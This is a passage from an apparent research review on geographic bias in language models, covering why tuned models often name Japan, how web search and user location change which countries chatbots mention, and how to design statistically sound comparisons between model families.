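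The ranking methods do work when the cause is narrow. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and it gave harmful answers 19 per cent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language model rated worst cut this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random cut it only to 14 per cent.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to Japan, Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, and most of the behaviours still appeared, though some were weaker. They suspect that the model had already learned what a chatbot's answers look like, and that tuning on almost any chatbot material brings out the whole set of habits. OLMo-3 had plenty of opportunity to learn this late in pretraining, when it trained on 100 billion tokens of material focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning,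 including Tülu 3.

A preference for Japanese examples could be one of these habits. That would explain why prompts about India and China in the tuning data do not lead to more answers about those countries. It would also make the effects of pretraining and tuning harder to separate, since the habit would come from the pretraining text but appear only after tuning.

None of the seven behaviours concerns which countries a model names, so this explanation extends Rosser and Lee's idea, and some evidence counts against it. The base-model prompt already steered OLMo-3 towards answers in the right form, but only 5 per cent of the usable answers named Japan. Asking the version trained only on code the same 1,320 questions would settle much of this. If it named Japan as often as the ordinary version does, Japanese examples in the tuning data could not be the main cause.

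### Why would different developers get similar results?

Japan's share rises in every family tested, although the developers tune their models separately. One possible reason is that people and models who rate answers prefer familiar ones. In preference training, the solution that best balances high ratings against staying close to the original model is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where y is an answer, r is its rating and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose that the rating includes a bonus for typical answers, equal to a × ln P_old(y), on top of a score s(y) for quality. Then

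P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(s(y) / β)

The bonus raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If a = β and two answers are equally good, training squares the ratio between their probabilities.

This could turn a slight preference into a strong one, but it doesn't fit the overall counts well. The OLMo-3 base model names the US 5.3 times as often as Japan. Squaring that ratio would put the US ahead 28 to one, but the finished model names Japan 2.8 times as often as the US.

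The totals do not completely rule out this effect, because it would act on each question separately. Japan could be the base model's most common answer by a small margin on many questions, while the US dominates the others. But to reach 37 per cent this way, Japan would have to be the most common answer on more than a third of the questions while making up, on average, at most about 13 per cent of the answers to those questions. Asking the base model each question a hundred times would show whether this is the case.

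The timing also doesn't fit this explanation, because most of the change happens before preference training. Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished model, the gap between the leading country and its rival widened in OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-2-32B but narrowed in OLMo-2-7B and the Think model. Mentions became more varied in three of the four models, whereas a bonus for typical answers should make them less varied.

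Shared tuning data fits the timing better. Ryan and colleagues list the data behind four assistants, two built on Llama 2 and two on Mistral. Three of the four learned from GPT-4's ratings of answers. Tülu 2, built on Llama 2, and Zephyr, built on Mistral, used the same UltraFeedback dataset. Tülu 2 and Starling, the other Mistral assistant, both had tuning examples that included ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT. Models from different developers can therefore learn from the same few sources, so a habit of one widely copied model could spread to many others.

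Such data can also contain languages that its users did not plan for. Tülu 2's developers meant to build an English assistant, but Ryan and colleagues found that 13 per cent of its supervised fine-tuning examples were in other languages, mostly because of ShareGPT. Japanese made up 1.6 per cent, slightly less than Korean, so the language mix itself is not an obvious reason for the model to favour Japan.

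Shared data would explain why Japan rises in every family, and differences in what each developer adds could explain why the US doesn't. Qwen's greater use of Chinese examples after tuning also suggests that developers add something of their own. But shared data would not explain why the copied model favoured Japan in the first place. Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba do not publish the tuning data for the eight models, so outsiders can't check how much they share.

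The tastes of the people who rate answers are a less likely cause. Bladon and Bent blame "the humans" in their title, but their experiment compares models before and after tuning and does not vary who rated the answers. Ryan and colleagues examined the rating model used to train Starling. It gave higher scores to an assistant that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one from the Middle East or Africa. In a separate set of questions about countries, it rated 99.4 per cent of other countries less favourably than the US.

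Despite this, Starling did not seem to pick up the bias, and a rating model with these preferences would favour the US, not Japan.

Qwen2.5-7B gives another reason to doubt that raters have trained models to favor Japan in general. After tuning, it names Japan slightly more often than any other country with a published count. But in Bladon and Bent's disputes, it favors China over Japan by odds of about 80 to 1, the most lopsided result they report for any of China's opponents. Tuning led this model to use Japan often as an example, but not to favor Japan in disputes.

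Another released model, OLMo-3 RL Zero, could help separate these explanations because its developers applied reward training directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. If it rarely names Japan, the case that the example answers are responsible would be stronger. If it often does, the preference must come from the base model or the rewards, and counting countries in the examples would not reveal the cause.

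## What do web search and information about the user change?

Web search and a user's location can both change which countries a chatbot mentions, sometimes completely, but no study has isolated how much either contributes to the differences between model families. Most researchers send questions to a model through a programming interface (API), which normally adds no search results, location or hidden instructions. But most people use a product such as the ChatGPT app, which can add all three.

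### From the question to the answer

A product can influence the choice of country at several points. The first is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message. DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, for example, can add the user's nearest city to these instructions, although the setting is off by default. The next is the search query. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT infers a general location from the user's internet address and may turn a request for restaurants "near me" into a search for "top restaurants San Francisco". It may also draw on saved memories about the user. The search engine then ranks the pages it finds, and the model selects what to use from them.

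When a search query contains "San Francisco", the country is already set. A search for typical breakfasts in Ethiopia comes after the model or the user has picked Ethiopia, so the search can improve the description but not change the choice of country.

*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API. Żatuchin asked the website for accounting software for freelancers from internet connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn, six times for each combination of city and language. When the question was in the country's official language, every answer named local suppliers, and only one of the 24 named a global brand. When it was in English, none of the 12 answers from Istanbul and Tallinn named a local supplier. The API, which had no location information, gave an American answer when asked in English.

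Questions asked in Turkish from Berlin mostly returned German suppliers, described in Turkish. In Wang and Suresh's test of models on their own, the language of the prompt largely determined which country's rules the answer was based on. A product with access to the user's location can avoid using the wrong country's rules for someone living abroad.

The effect disappeared for project management software, where no answer named a local supplier in any language. Żatuchin suggests that national tax rules explain the difference. His test is small, and he runs a company that sells this kind of measurement. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model answers visitors who are not logged in, so the website and the API may have differed in model as well as location.

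### Asking for the news

BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues, in *Using LLMs for News* (2026), tested products with live search. They typed "Give me todays news" into ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, using a VPN to appear to be in each of 18 countries. They did this three times a day for six days in February 2026 and collected 972 answers. They used a program to extract the places mentioned in each answer, then averaged the distances from the user's apparent location on a scale from 0 (entirely local news) to 1 (the most distant).

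They then grouped the countries by the share of people who use the internet. ChatGPT was the most local in the group above 90 per cent, with a score of 0.37. Gemini reached 0.45 in the group between 70 and 90 per cent, and Perplexity's answers were most global in the group below 70 per cent. The United States dominated the answers from every location. Internet use did not explain which other countries appeared, since India and Kenya were prominent while South Korea and Britain were not.

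BhanuSree and colleagues conclude that users in the southern hemisphere get less local news, but distance is a poor measure of this. Berlin is about 900 kilometres from Paris and nearly 12,000 from Buenos Aires, so the same story about Germany makes an Argentine user's news look far less local than a French user's. That could account for much of the gap between France (0.25) and Argentina (0.63). The researchers also didn't run the test without search, and they leave open whether the search engine, the training data or world events caused the American lead.

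A larger study measured where news sites were from rather than their distance. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, turned 1,901 recent events in nine countries into questions for three search engines and four models with search switched on. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also in the 24-language comparison. When users asked from their own country in its main language, an average of 41.3 per cent of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The models' shares were 3.6 (GPT) to 11.6 (Perplexity) percentage points lower.

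The choice of search engine can matter more than the choice of model. Those four models differ by about 8 points, whereas in Peru the domestic share differed by more than 20 points between Google and the other search engines. Part of the gap between models may also be an artefact of measurement, because the researchers could see every page the other models retrieved but only the pages GPT cited.

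### Whose websites do the answers cite?

In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) examined the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. For health questions in English, local websites made up 48 per cent of the citations in Australia and 41 per cent in Britain, but 2.3 per cent in India and 0.2 per cent in Nigeria. These figures probably understate the local share, because the researchers identified local websites by national web endings such as .in, and many Indian organisations use .com.

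Switching to the local language raised the share from 17 to 58 per cent in Japan and from 3 to 36 per cent in South Korea. So search can reinforce bare models' tendency to answer about a country where people speak the language of the question.

Citations also differ sharply between products. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of the sites Qwen cited had Chinese titles, while about 75 per cent of those cited by ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Grok had English titles. Some Chinese products also favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's Wenxin, for example, took 24 per cent of its citations from Baidu's sites, almost 14 times the share those sites received on other platforms.

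If Chinese web pages mention China more than other pages do, a Qwen product with search could mention China more often than the Qwen model does without search. But a Chinese page can also describe a festival in Kyoto, so counting where sources come from can't replace counting the countries in the answers.

### The same model with search on and off

Several researchers have tested the same model with and without search, but they measured accuracy, not which countries the model mentions. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested everyday knowledge in French, and *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) tested understanding of videos from different cultures.

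| Test | Model | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturALL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| CulturALL | Qwen-Max | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| CulturALL | Qwen3-235B | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| French everyday knowledge | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| French everyday knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
| Cultural videos | GPT-5 | 42.2% | 44.8% |

Web search can reverse the order of two families. Llama scored slightly higher than Qwen on the French questions without search, but much lower with it. The effect of search also varies within a family. Two Qwen models gained almost nothing on CulturALL, while a third gained 32 points on the French questions. According to the paper on the French questions, newer models may write better search queries.

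Those tests don't show whether the models or their search tools caused the differences. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, came closer to separating the two by testing several models with the same search system on questions about local culture. GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points from search, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing.

Even correct search results may not close the gaps between countries. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked six models about some 2,000 companies listed on stock markets around the world. Supplying a correct Wikipedia summary raised accuracy, but the models still tended to do better on the markets where they had done well without it.

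In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Google researchers Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on both writing and facts, with and without Google search. Search raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia from 60 to 74 per cent. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the model picked Real Madrid without search, but correctly chose "coffee" (the club Ethiopian Coffee) with it.

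But search also made Gemini more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype. People from ten countries rated stories set in their own country and found the versions written with search no better informed about their culture than those written without it. The researchers also tested two models from other developers with a purpose-built collection of cultural texts. That collection also favoured the United States, which was the subject of about 19 per cent of the entries in one of its sources and 25 per cent in another.

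The stories and most of the quiz questions in Google's study specified a country, so the results don't show whether search changes which country a model picks.

### Putting the user's country in the prompt

Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a model knows the user's country but the request has nothing to do with it. They call it location leakage when the answer mentions that country anyway. The leakage rate is

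λ = (1/n) Σ L

where n is the number of answers and L is 1 if an answer names the country supplied and 0 if it does not.

The researchers combined 100 neutral requests with each of 193 countries, for a planned 19,300 answers per model and method. They put the country in a short user profile before the request, in the system prompt, or in both. When Qwen was given the profile of a user from Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, it wrote, "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

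| Model | User profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Which model family leaks more depends on where the country appears. Claude leaked more than GPT when the country was in the user profile, but less than a third as much when it was in the system prompt. Two companies using the same model could therefore get quite different answers if they put the country in different places.

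Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04 per cent, which makes Llama's 31.7 per cent about 793 times as high. That ratio exaggerates the effect because a model given no location matches only if it happens to name the country assigned to that run. Even a model that named a random country in every answer would score only about 0.5 per cent.

The absolute rates are uncertain too. The system prompt included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local detail. A program counted an answer if it contained any word of more than three letters from the country's name, so "islands" was enough for the Solomon Islands, while an answer that mentioned Bishkek but not Kyrgyzstan would not count. For Llama with a user profile, the published count of 1,714 leaks is also too low for a rate of 22.3 per cent of 19,300 answers, which would be about 4,300.

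As a control, Col and Chan replaced the country in the profile with the word "Unknown". Llama used that word in 0.5 to 2.9 per cent of its answers, in phrases such as "the kingdom of Unknown". Some of these may be ordinary uses of the word, but the low rates suggest that most leakage comes from naming a country, not from including a profile.

### Fitting the user without overdoing it

*LUCid* (2026), a study of personalisation, found that models without information about the user mostly answered location-sensitive questions as if the user lived in a Western country. Knowing that a user lives in Kenya may well help a model answer a question about daily meals, but a Kenyan who asks for a metaphor about time probably does not need one about Kenya.

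Models that respond strongly to the user's location when it helps may also do so when it doesn't. In DiSCo, Llama followed the stated location more often than GPT did, and it also leaked more than GPT under all three of Col and Chan's methods. Claude fits this pattern less well, because it followed the location almost as often as Llama in DiSCo but rarely leaked from the system prompt. The two studies used different versions of all three families, so Claude's results are only weak evidence that a model can use location when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't.

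Training a model to ignore irrelevant locations may be difficult. Col and Chan fine-tuned Llama on examples that gave the same neutral answer for every country, but leakage fell only from 13.7 to 13.6 per cent.

Location also complicates the measures of skew. Suppose one user in each of 193 countries gets answers only about their own country. The pooled answers would have a normalised entropy of 1, although each user would see only one country. A study of products therefore needs to report the variety each user sees as well as the variety across all users.

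### What a test of products can show

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested eight free chatbots as the public used them in 2025. Experts scored short answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, accuracy, balance and tone. The answers covered 30 topics from 15 countries, such as caste in India and the health service in Britain. Grok had the highest average (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10) and Perplexity (4.03). DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63) had the lowest.

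Unlike a test through an API, these scores are good evidence of what someone using a free chatbot would have received. They can't show that Grok's underlying model knows more than DeepSeek's. Dragomir and colleagues note that providers may change the model, filters or search system without notice. Grok and Gemini often gave more recent election and migration figures, which could come from better search or from newer training data. Microsoft's Copilot, another of the eight chatbots, has relied largely on OpenAI's models, so a product's brand does not always identify a model family. The topics already specified a country, so the study did not test which countries the chatbots choose when none is specified.

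### How much of the difference between families comes from search?

Web search very probably did not affect the results of the 24-language study, which used default settings. APIs generally leave search off unless the caller turns it on. Qwen's preference for Japan and Command-R's for the United States therefore almost certainly come from the models themselves.

The share is unknown for the products people use. Search could make model families more alike if they retrieve the same pages, or less alike if each uses a different search engine, as the gap between Qwen's and ChatGPT's citations suggests.

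A direct test would ask the same eight models the 1,320 open questions with search on and off, and with and without a user location. In English, that would take 42,240 answers, about a sixth of the number in the 24-language study. Giving every model the same search system, as Chen and colleagues did, would show how the models differ in using it. Repeating the test with each company's own search would show how much the choice of search system adds to those differences.

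## How far does a comparison depend on which version is tested?

Even when models have no access to web search or the user's location, the choice of version can determine how model families compare. At least two sizes each of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 answered the same 1,320 open questions in English. Ranking the three families by how much they favour Japan over the United States could give any of the six possible orders, depending on which instruct model was tested from each.

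### Different sizes of the same generation

The table shows counts from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues for nine instruct models. Japan's share is its percentage of all mentions of the two countries, so 50 per cent is a tie. The last column is the gap between the countries divided by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation.

| Version | Japan | US | Japan's share of the two | Gap in standard errors |
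|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 407 | 391 | 51% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 417 | 333 | 56% | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 269 | 217 | 55% | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 250 | 285 | 47% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 321 | 304 | 51% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 489 | 247 | 66% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 343 | 386 | 47% | 1.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 163 | 566 | 22% | 16.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 221 | 368 | 38% | 6.1 |

Qwen2.5 puts Japan first at 7B and 32B but the US first at 72B. Gemma-2 switches from Japan to the US between 9B and 27B. Llama-3.1 puts Japan first at both sizes, though only narrowly in the smaller model.

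Averaged over model sizes, Japan's share is 51 per cent for Gemma, 53 for Llama and 55 for Qwen. Those averages are much closer together than the shares for the three Qwen models.

OLMo-2 stands out because both sizes clearly favour the US, but OLMo-3 names Japan most often. Adding the two finished OLMo-3 models gives eleven models from four families. Differences between families then account for only 5 per cent of the variation in Japan's share, compared with 68 per cent for differences between the two OLMo generations and 27 per cent for differences between models of the same family and generation. OLMo is the only family here with two generations, so the 68 per cent may be unusually high. Even so, knowing who made one of these models barely helps predict whether it favours the US or Japan.

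### Could the order be chance?

Gemma-2-27b gave a usable answer to 1,311 questions and mentioned Japan 250 times and the US 285 times. To find the sampling error, score each answer +1 if it names only Japan, −1 if it names only the US, and 0 otherwise. If no answer names both, the standard error of the total is

SE = √(J + U − (J − U)²/n)

where J and U are the two counts and n is the number of answers. This comes to 23.1, so the gap of 35 mentions is about 1.5 standard errors. A model with no preference between the two countries would produce a gap at least that large about 13 per cent of the time. Answers that name both countries would make the standard error smaller, but it would take more than 100 of them to bring the gap up to the usual threshold of 1.96, and the prompt asks the model to choose one place.

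By the same calculation, the order is also uncertain for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's switch from Japan to the US between 32B and 72B could therefore be chance. However, Japan led by two to one at 32B, and the drop from that ratio at 72B could not be chance.

The true uncertainty is larger because the questions are related. Each of the 66 subtopics has 20 questions, and a model that associates crafts with Japan will probably name Japan in many of the 20 answers about crafts. Those answers are partly repeats of a single preference, so they carry less information than 20 unrelated ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction from an earlier guide, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

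SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

SE is the standard error of an average score, s_i and s_j are the scores of two different questions in the same subtopic, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum runs over all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If scores within a subtopic tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

When all groups are the same size, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. ρ cannot be calculated from the published totals, but it is probably above zero, since the US overtakes Japan on geography and the economy. With m = 20, a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard error 1.4 times as large, and 0.1 makes it 1.7 times. At 0.1, Japan's lead in Llama-3.1-70B shrinks from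 3.1 standard errors to 1.8, and its lead in Gemma-2-9b from 2.4 to 1.4. Only Qwen2.5-32B and the two OLMo-2 models would still have a clear favourite.

This correction matters if the aim is to describe cultural questions in general. Someone interested only in these 66 subtopics could use a smaller correction.

When two models answer the same questions, a researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. If both models tend to name Japan on the same questions, that shared variation cancels out, making the comparison more precise than one that treats the two results separately. Without the individual answers, only the less precise comparison is possible. It gives a difference of 2.7 standard errors between the two Gemma models and 7.6 between Qwen2.5-32B and 72B, before any allowance for related questions. The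 Gemma models may therefore differ even though the larger one's favourite country is uncertain.

### How large must a gap between families be?

Judging by the eleven models above, Japan's share varies among models of the same family and generation with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Sampling error accounts for only about 2 of those points. If a study tests one version from each of two families, this variation alone gives the difference between them a standard error of about 13 points. The difference would have to exceed roughly 25 to 30 points to be clear evidence that the families themselves differ.

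Few of the gaps in the 24-language study are that large. Calculated the same way, Japan's share there is 31 per cent for Command-R, 46 for GPT, 50 for Gemini, 57 for Claude, 58 for Magistral, 68 for DeepSeek, 72 for Llama and 79 for Qwen. The 11-point gap between Claude and GPT could easily come from the choice of claude-3.5-haiku and gpt-4o-mini to represent the two families.

The 48-point gap between Qwen and Command-R is much harder to explain that way, but they are the two extremes of eight models, and extremes tend to be far apart. A fairer test uses all eight, whose standard deviation is 15 points, compared with 9 points for models within one generation. If the eight developers' models varied no more than models within one generation do, a difference this large between the two standard deviations would still occur a little more than one time in ten. This is some evidence of real differences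 between the families, but far less than one might expect from thousands of answers per model. The calculation is rough because the 15-point figure covers 24 languages and the 9-point figure covers only English.

### Do larger models lean the same way?

Larger models favour Japan more in Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, and less in Gemma-2. In Qwen2.5, the middle-sized model favours it most. These counts give no reason to expect a flagship to lean more towards either country than the cheaper models in its family do.

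Model size has a more consistent effect on answers to factual questions. *Location Not Found* tested 32 models with questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and measured how much more often they gave the American answer than its overlap with local answers would explain. The excess ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4 and was higher in larger models, both before and after tuning.

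The scoring may explain why the open questions do not show the same pattern. *Location Not Found* counts an American answer even when the model lists it alongside the local one. For example, a model asked in Korean for a phone code might list the codes for Korea, the US and Japan. When tuning made models list more answers, their American scores also rose, with a correlation of 0.95. If larger models also list more answers, they would score higher even if they were no more likely to choose the US when limited to one place.

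Size also affects how favourably models treat countries. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, had 16 models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families label sentences in which only the country's name changed. The right label did not depend on the country. For example, a government whose funding claims fail fact-checking is not credible, whether it is Sweden's or Algeria's. The models still tended to favour Western and richer countries, and larger models showed stronger biases.

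The gap between two versions can be even wider in value surveys. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models with the survey behind the cultural map that Tao and colleagues used for GPT. They could place only ten on the map, because the other two refused to answer some questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were 3.1 units apart on that map, while GPT-4o was only 0.5 units from Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, and 0.8 from Qwen2.5-7B. Within Qwen2.5, the 3B and 7B models were 4.8 units apart, mostly because the smaller one gave much more secular answers.

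Part of this scatter is noise. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeats of one prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between models' average answers. Above 1, the noise is larger than the differences the survey is meant to detect. That happened in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions. The measure is deliberately strict, since adding the two kinds of noise overstates their combined size if they are independent. Some of the prompts also changed the tone from neutral to friendly or combative, which is more than a change of wording. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

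A small model is sometimes a good substitute for a large one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o differed by less than 3 per cent on forced choices between places in the audit by Kerche and colleagues. The same two models are far apart on the values map, so agreement on one test does not show that two models will agree on another.

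### The same question in other words

Rewording a prompt can change a model's most common answer even when the version stays the same. When Janowicz and colleagues moved the "please" in their request to name a country, GPT-5.1's most common answer changed from Japan (168 of 200 replies) to Canada (104 of 200). A third country appeared only when they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, so the other 96 replies to the second wording must have been Japan.

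Moving one word clearly weakened the preference for Japan, whose share fell from 84 to 48 per cent, a change of about eight standard errors. Canada led by 104 to 96 under the second wording, but that lead could easily be due to chance and does not establish a preference for Canada.

A test with 1,320 different questions should be less fragile, because quirks of wording in individual questions tend to cancel out. But every question in the 24-language study also carried the same instruction to be brief and choose a place. If that instruction makes a model more likely to choose Japan, adding more questions with the same instruction will not remove the effect.

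Wording can also change how models rank. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models to agree or disagree with statements in a bias test, using five equivalent versions of the question. With three different wordings, 10.5 per cent of the answers changed at least once on average, compared with 6.3 per cent when the researchers repeated one wording three times, so more than half of that instability would have appeared without any change of wording. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had a large lead and came first under all five versions, but Claude ranged from third to sixth and DeepSeek from fourth to seventh.

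### The task around the question

People often ask for a country as part of a larger task, such as writing a school essay or a video script. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether making the choice within such a task changes which countries models prefer. They gave five models pairs drawn from 15 countries and asked which has better "vibes", more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture, and which is more democratic or has a higher life expectancy. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

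Each question came either on its own or inside one of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In the writing tasks, the model could reason at some length before choosing. Every pair appeared in both orders, 20 times each, for a total of 126,000 choices per model. A second experiment, about outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money, brought the overall total to more than 1.2 million.

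For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of settings and tested whether the model's choices differed. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. As a control, the researchers also reworded the prompts and varied the temperature for Llama-3.3-70B. For that model, changing the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, rewording in 3 of 30, and temperature in 8 of 150. About 5 per cent of such tests come out significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect, and three or more significant results for rewording would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

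The weak effect of rewording does not necessarily conflict with the experiment on naming a country, because a forced choice between Kenya and Peru leaves less room for small cues than an open request, which any country might satisfy. The control also covered only one of the five models.

Part of the effect of the setting may cancel out when researchers compare families, because a shift that all models share changes each model's score but not the order of the models. On the four matters of taste, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than their own average when writing a vlog, and countries of the Global North higher when asked the question on its own. But the shift was stronger in some models than in others. The setting mattered in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in only 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the gap between those two models depends on the setting.

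The 24-language study asked each open question on its own. That is a reasonable choice, but a model family that names Japan most often in that setting might name another country in a travel script.

### Designing a fair comparison

A sound comparison starts with models of the same tier released within a few months of each other, but the 24-language study did not have such a set.

A comparison between families also needs several versions per family, ideally two tiers from each of two generations. If versions varied independently, testing four per family would cut the standard error of the difference between families from about 13 points to about 6.5. Asking a single version more questions could not achieve the same reduction, however many were added.

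Studies should report the exact identifier of each model they test. Jeripity Venkata used dated names such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and avoided names ending in "latest", which point to different models over time. The third model in that study, gemini-2.5-flash, has no date in its name. The paper describes all three models as the most capable in their families, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a higher tier than Flash. Even with a dated name and a temperature of 0, differences in computing equipment can change a model's answers.

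Repeated samples help to separate a model's consistent tendencies from chance variation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), between 10 and 34 per cent of the variation in output came from running the same model on the same prompt again. But *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that if a study uses one prompt and one model, consistent repeats support conclusions about only that prompt and that model. Testing several wordings and languages is therefore more valuable than repeating one wording many times.

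The judge should come from outside the families under test. *Location Not Found* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge answers from models that included Gemini, then repeated the judging with GPT-5-mini. The two judges' scores for American bias correlated at 0.99 across models, which suggests that the choice of judge matters little when the task is to spot specific answers. It can matter a great deal when the task is subjective. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the choice among three judges accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in a set of safety ratings, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

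Researchers should also report missing answers. In *Location Not Found*, 5 to 51 per cent of responses had no recognisable answer, depending on the model, and models that answered more often scored higher for American bias. Leaving out the responses without a recognisable answer kept the ranking of models broadly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

Messing's method shows how to divide effort among these requirements. In simplified form, the variance of a model's average score is

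Var = σ²_question/N + σ²_wording/W + σ²_judge/M + other terms

where N, W and M are the numbers of questions, wordings and judges. Adding questions shrinks the first term and leaves the next two alone. This is why conventional standard errors, which include only the first, become more misleading as a test grows. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology they were 53 to 70 per cent too small.

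A small trial run can show which source of error is largest. In the safety test, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each nearly halved the standard error but cost nine times as much. Using five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the standard error by only another 5 per cent.

For a comparison of families, the same reasoning gives a model of the form

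score = overall average + family + generation + size + wording + language + error

with extra terms for combinations, such as a family that reacts unusually to one language. The family term is then what remains after the others have taken their share. If it is small beside the generation and size terms, the sensible conclusion is about versions.

Such a study need not be larger than the existing 24-language one. It could cover four developers with four versions each, and ask 330 questions (five per subtopic) in six languages, with three wordings and two samples of each. That would produce 190,080 answers, three-quarters of the number in the existing study. Related questions partly repeat each other, so cutting them from 20 to five per subtopic would lose less precision than cutting unrelated questions. With a correlation of 0.1 within subtopics, the standard error from the choice of questions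 would rise by about 40 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the questions were unrelated.

It takes little extra work to add a test whose right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise. If this test shows that one sample favours Japan more than the other, something is wrong with the method.

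### Was Claude the least biased?

The forced-choice test in *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least biased of ten models. The table shows whether the design described above supports that claim.

| Requirement | What the study did | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same tier and period | Compared leading models of mid-2024 with small or older ones | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against GPT-4o is a fair match; GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are not |
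| Several versions per family | Two each for Claude, GPT and Gemini | The two GPT scores are 3.7 points apart |
| Dated identifiers | Gave product names and a three-month testing period | A new GPT-4o version came out during that period |
| Repeated samples | One reply per prompt | Luck and habit are mixed together |
| Wordings and languages | Varied the wording within categories, in English only | The paper says the results were similar but gives no figures |
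| Outside judge | The researchers sorted replies by discussion | No AI judge to favour a family, but no measure of agreement |
| Variance split | None | No estimate of how much is due to family |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked a region on 25 of the 100 prompts, Claude 3 Opus on 32, and GPT-4o on 58. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is about five standard errors, and it would still be clear even if related prompts made the uncertainty 1.7 times as large. So there is good evidence that these two Claude models picked a region less often than GPT-4o did in the summer of 2024.

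Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored too close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank the three, and the score measures how readily a model chooses, not how balanced it is between regions. The results therefore do not support the claim that Claude was the least biased of all.

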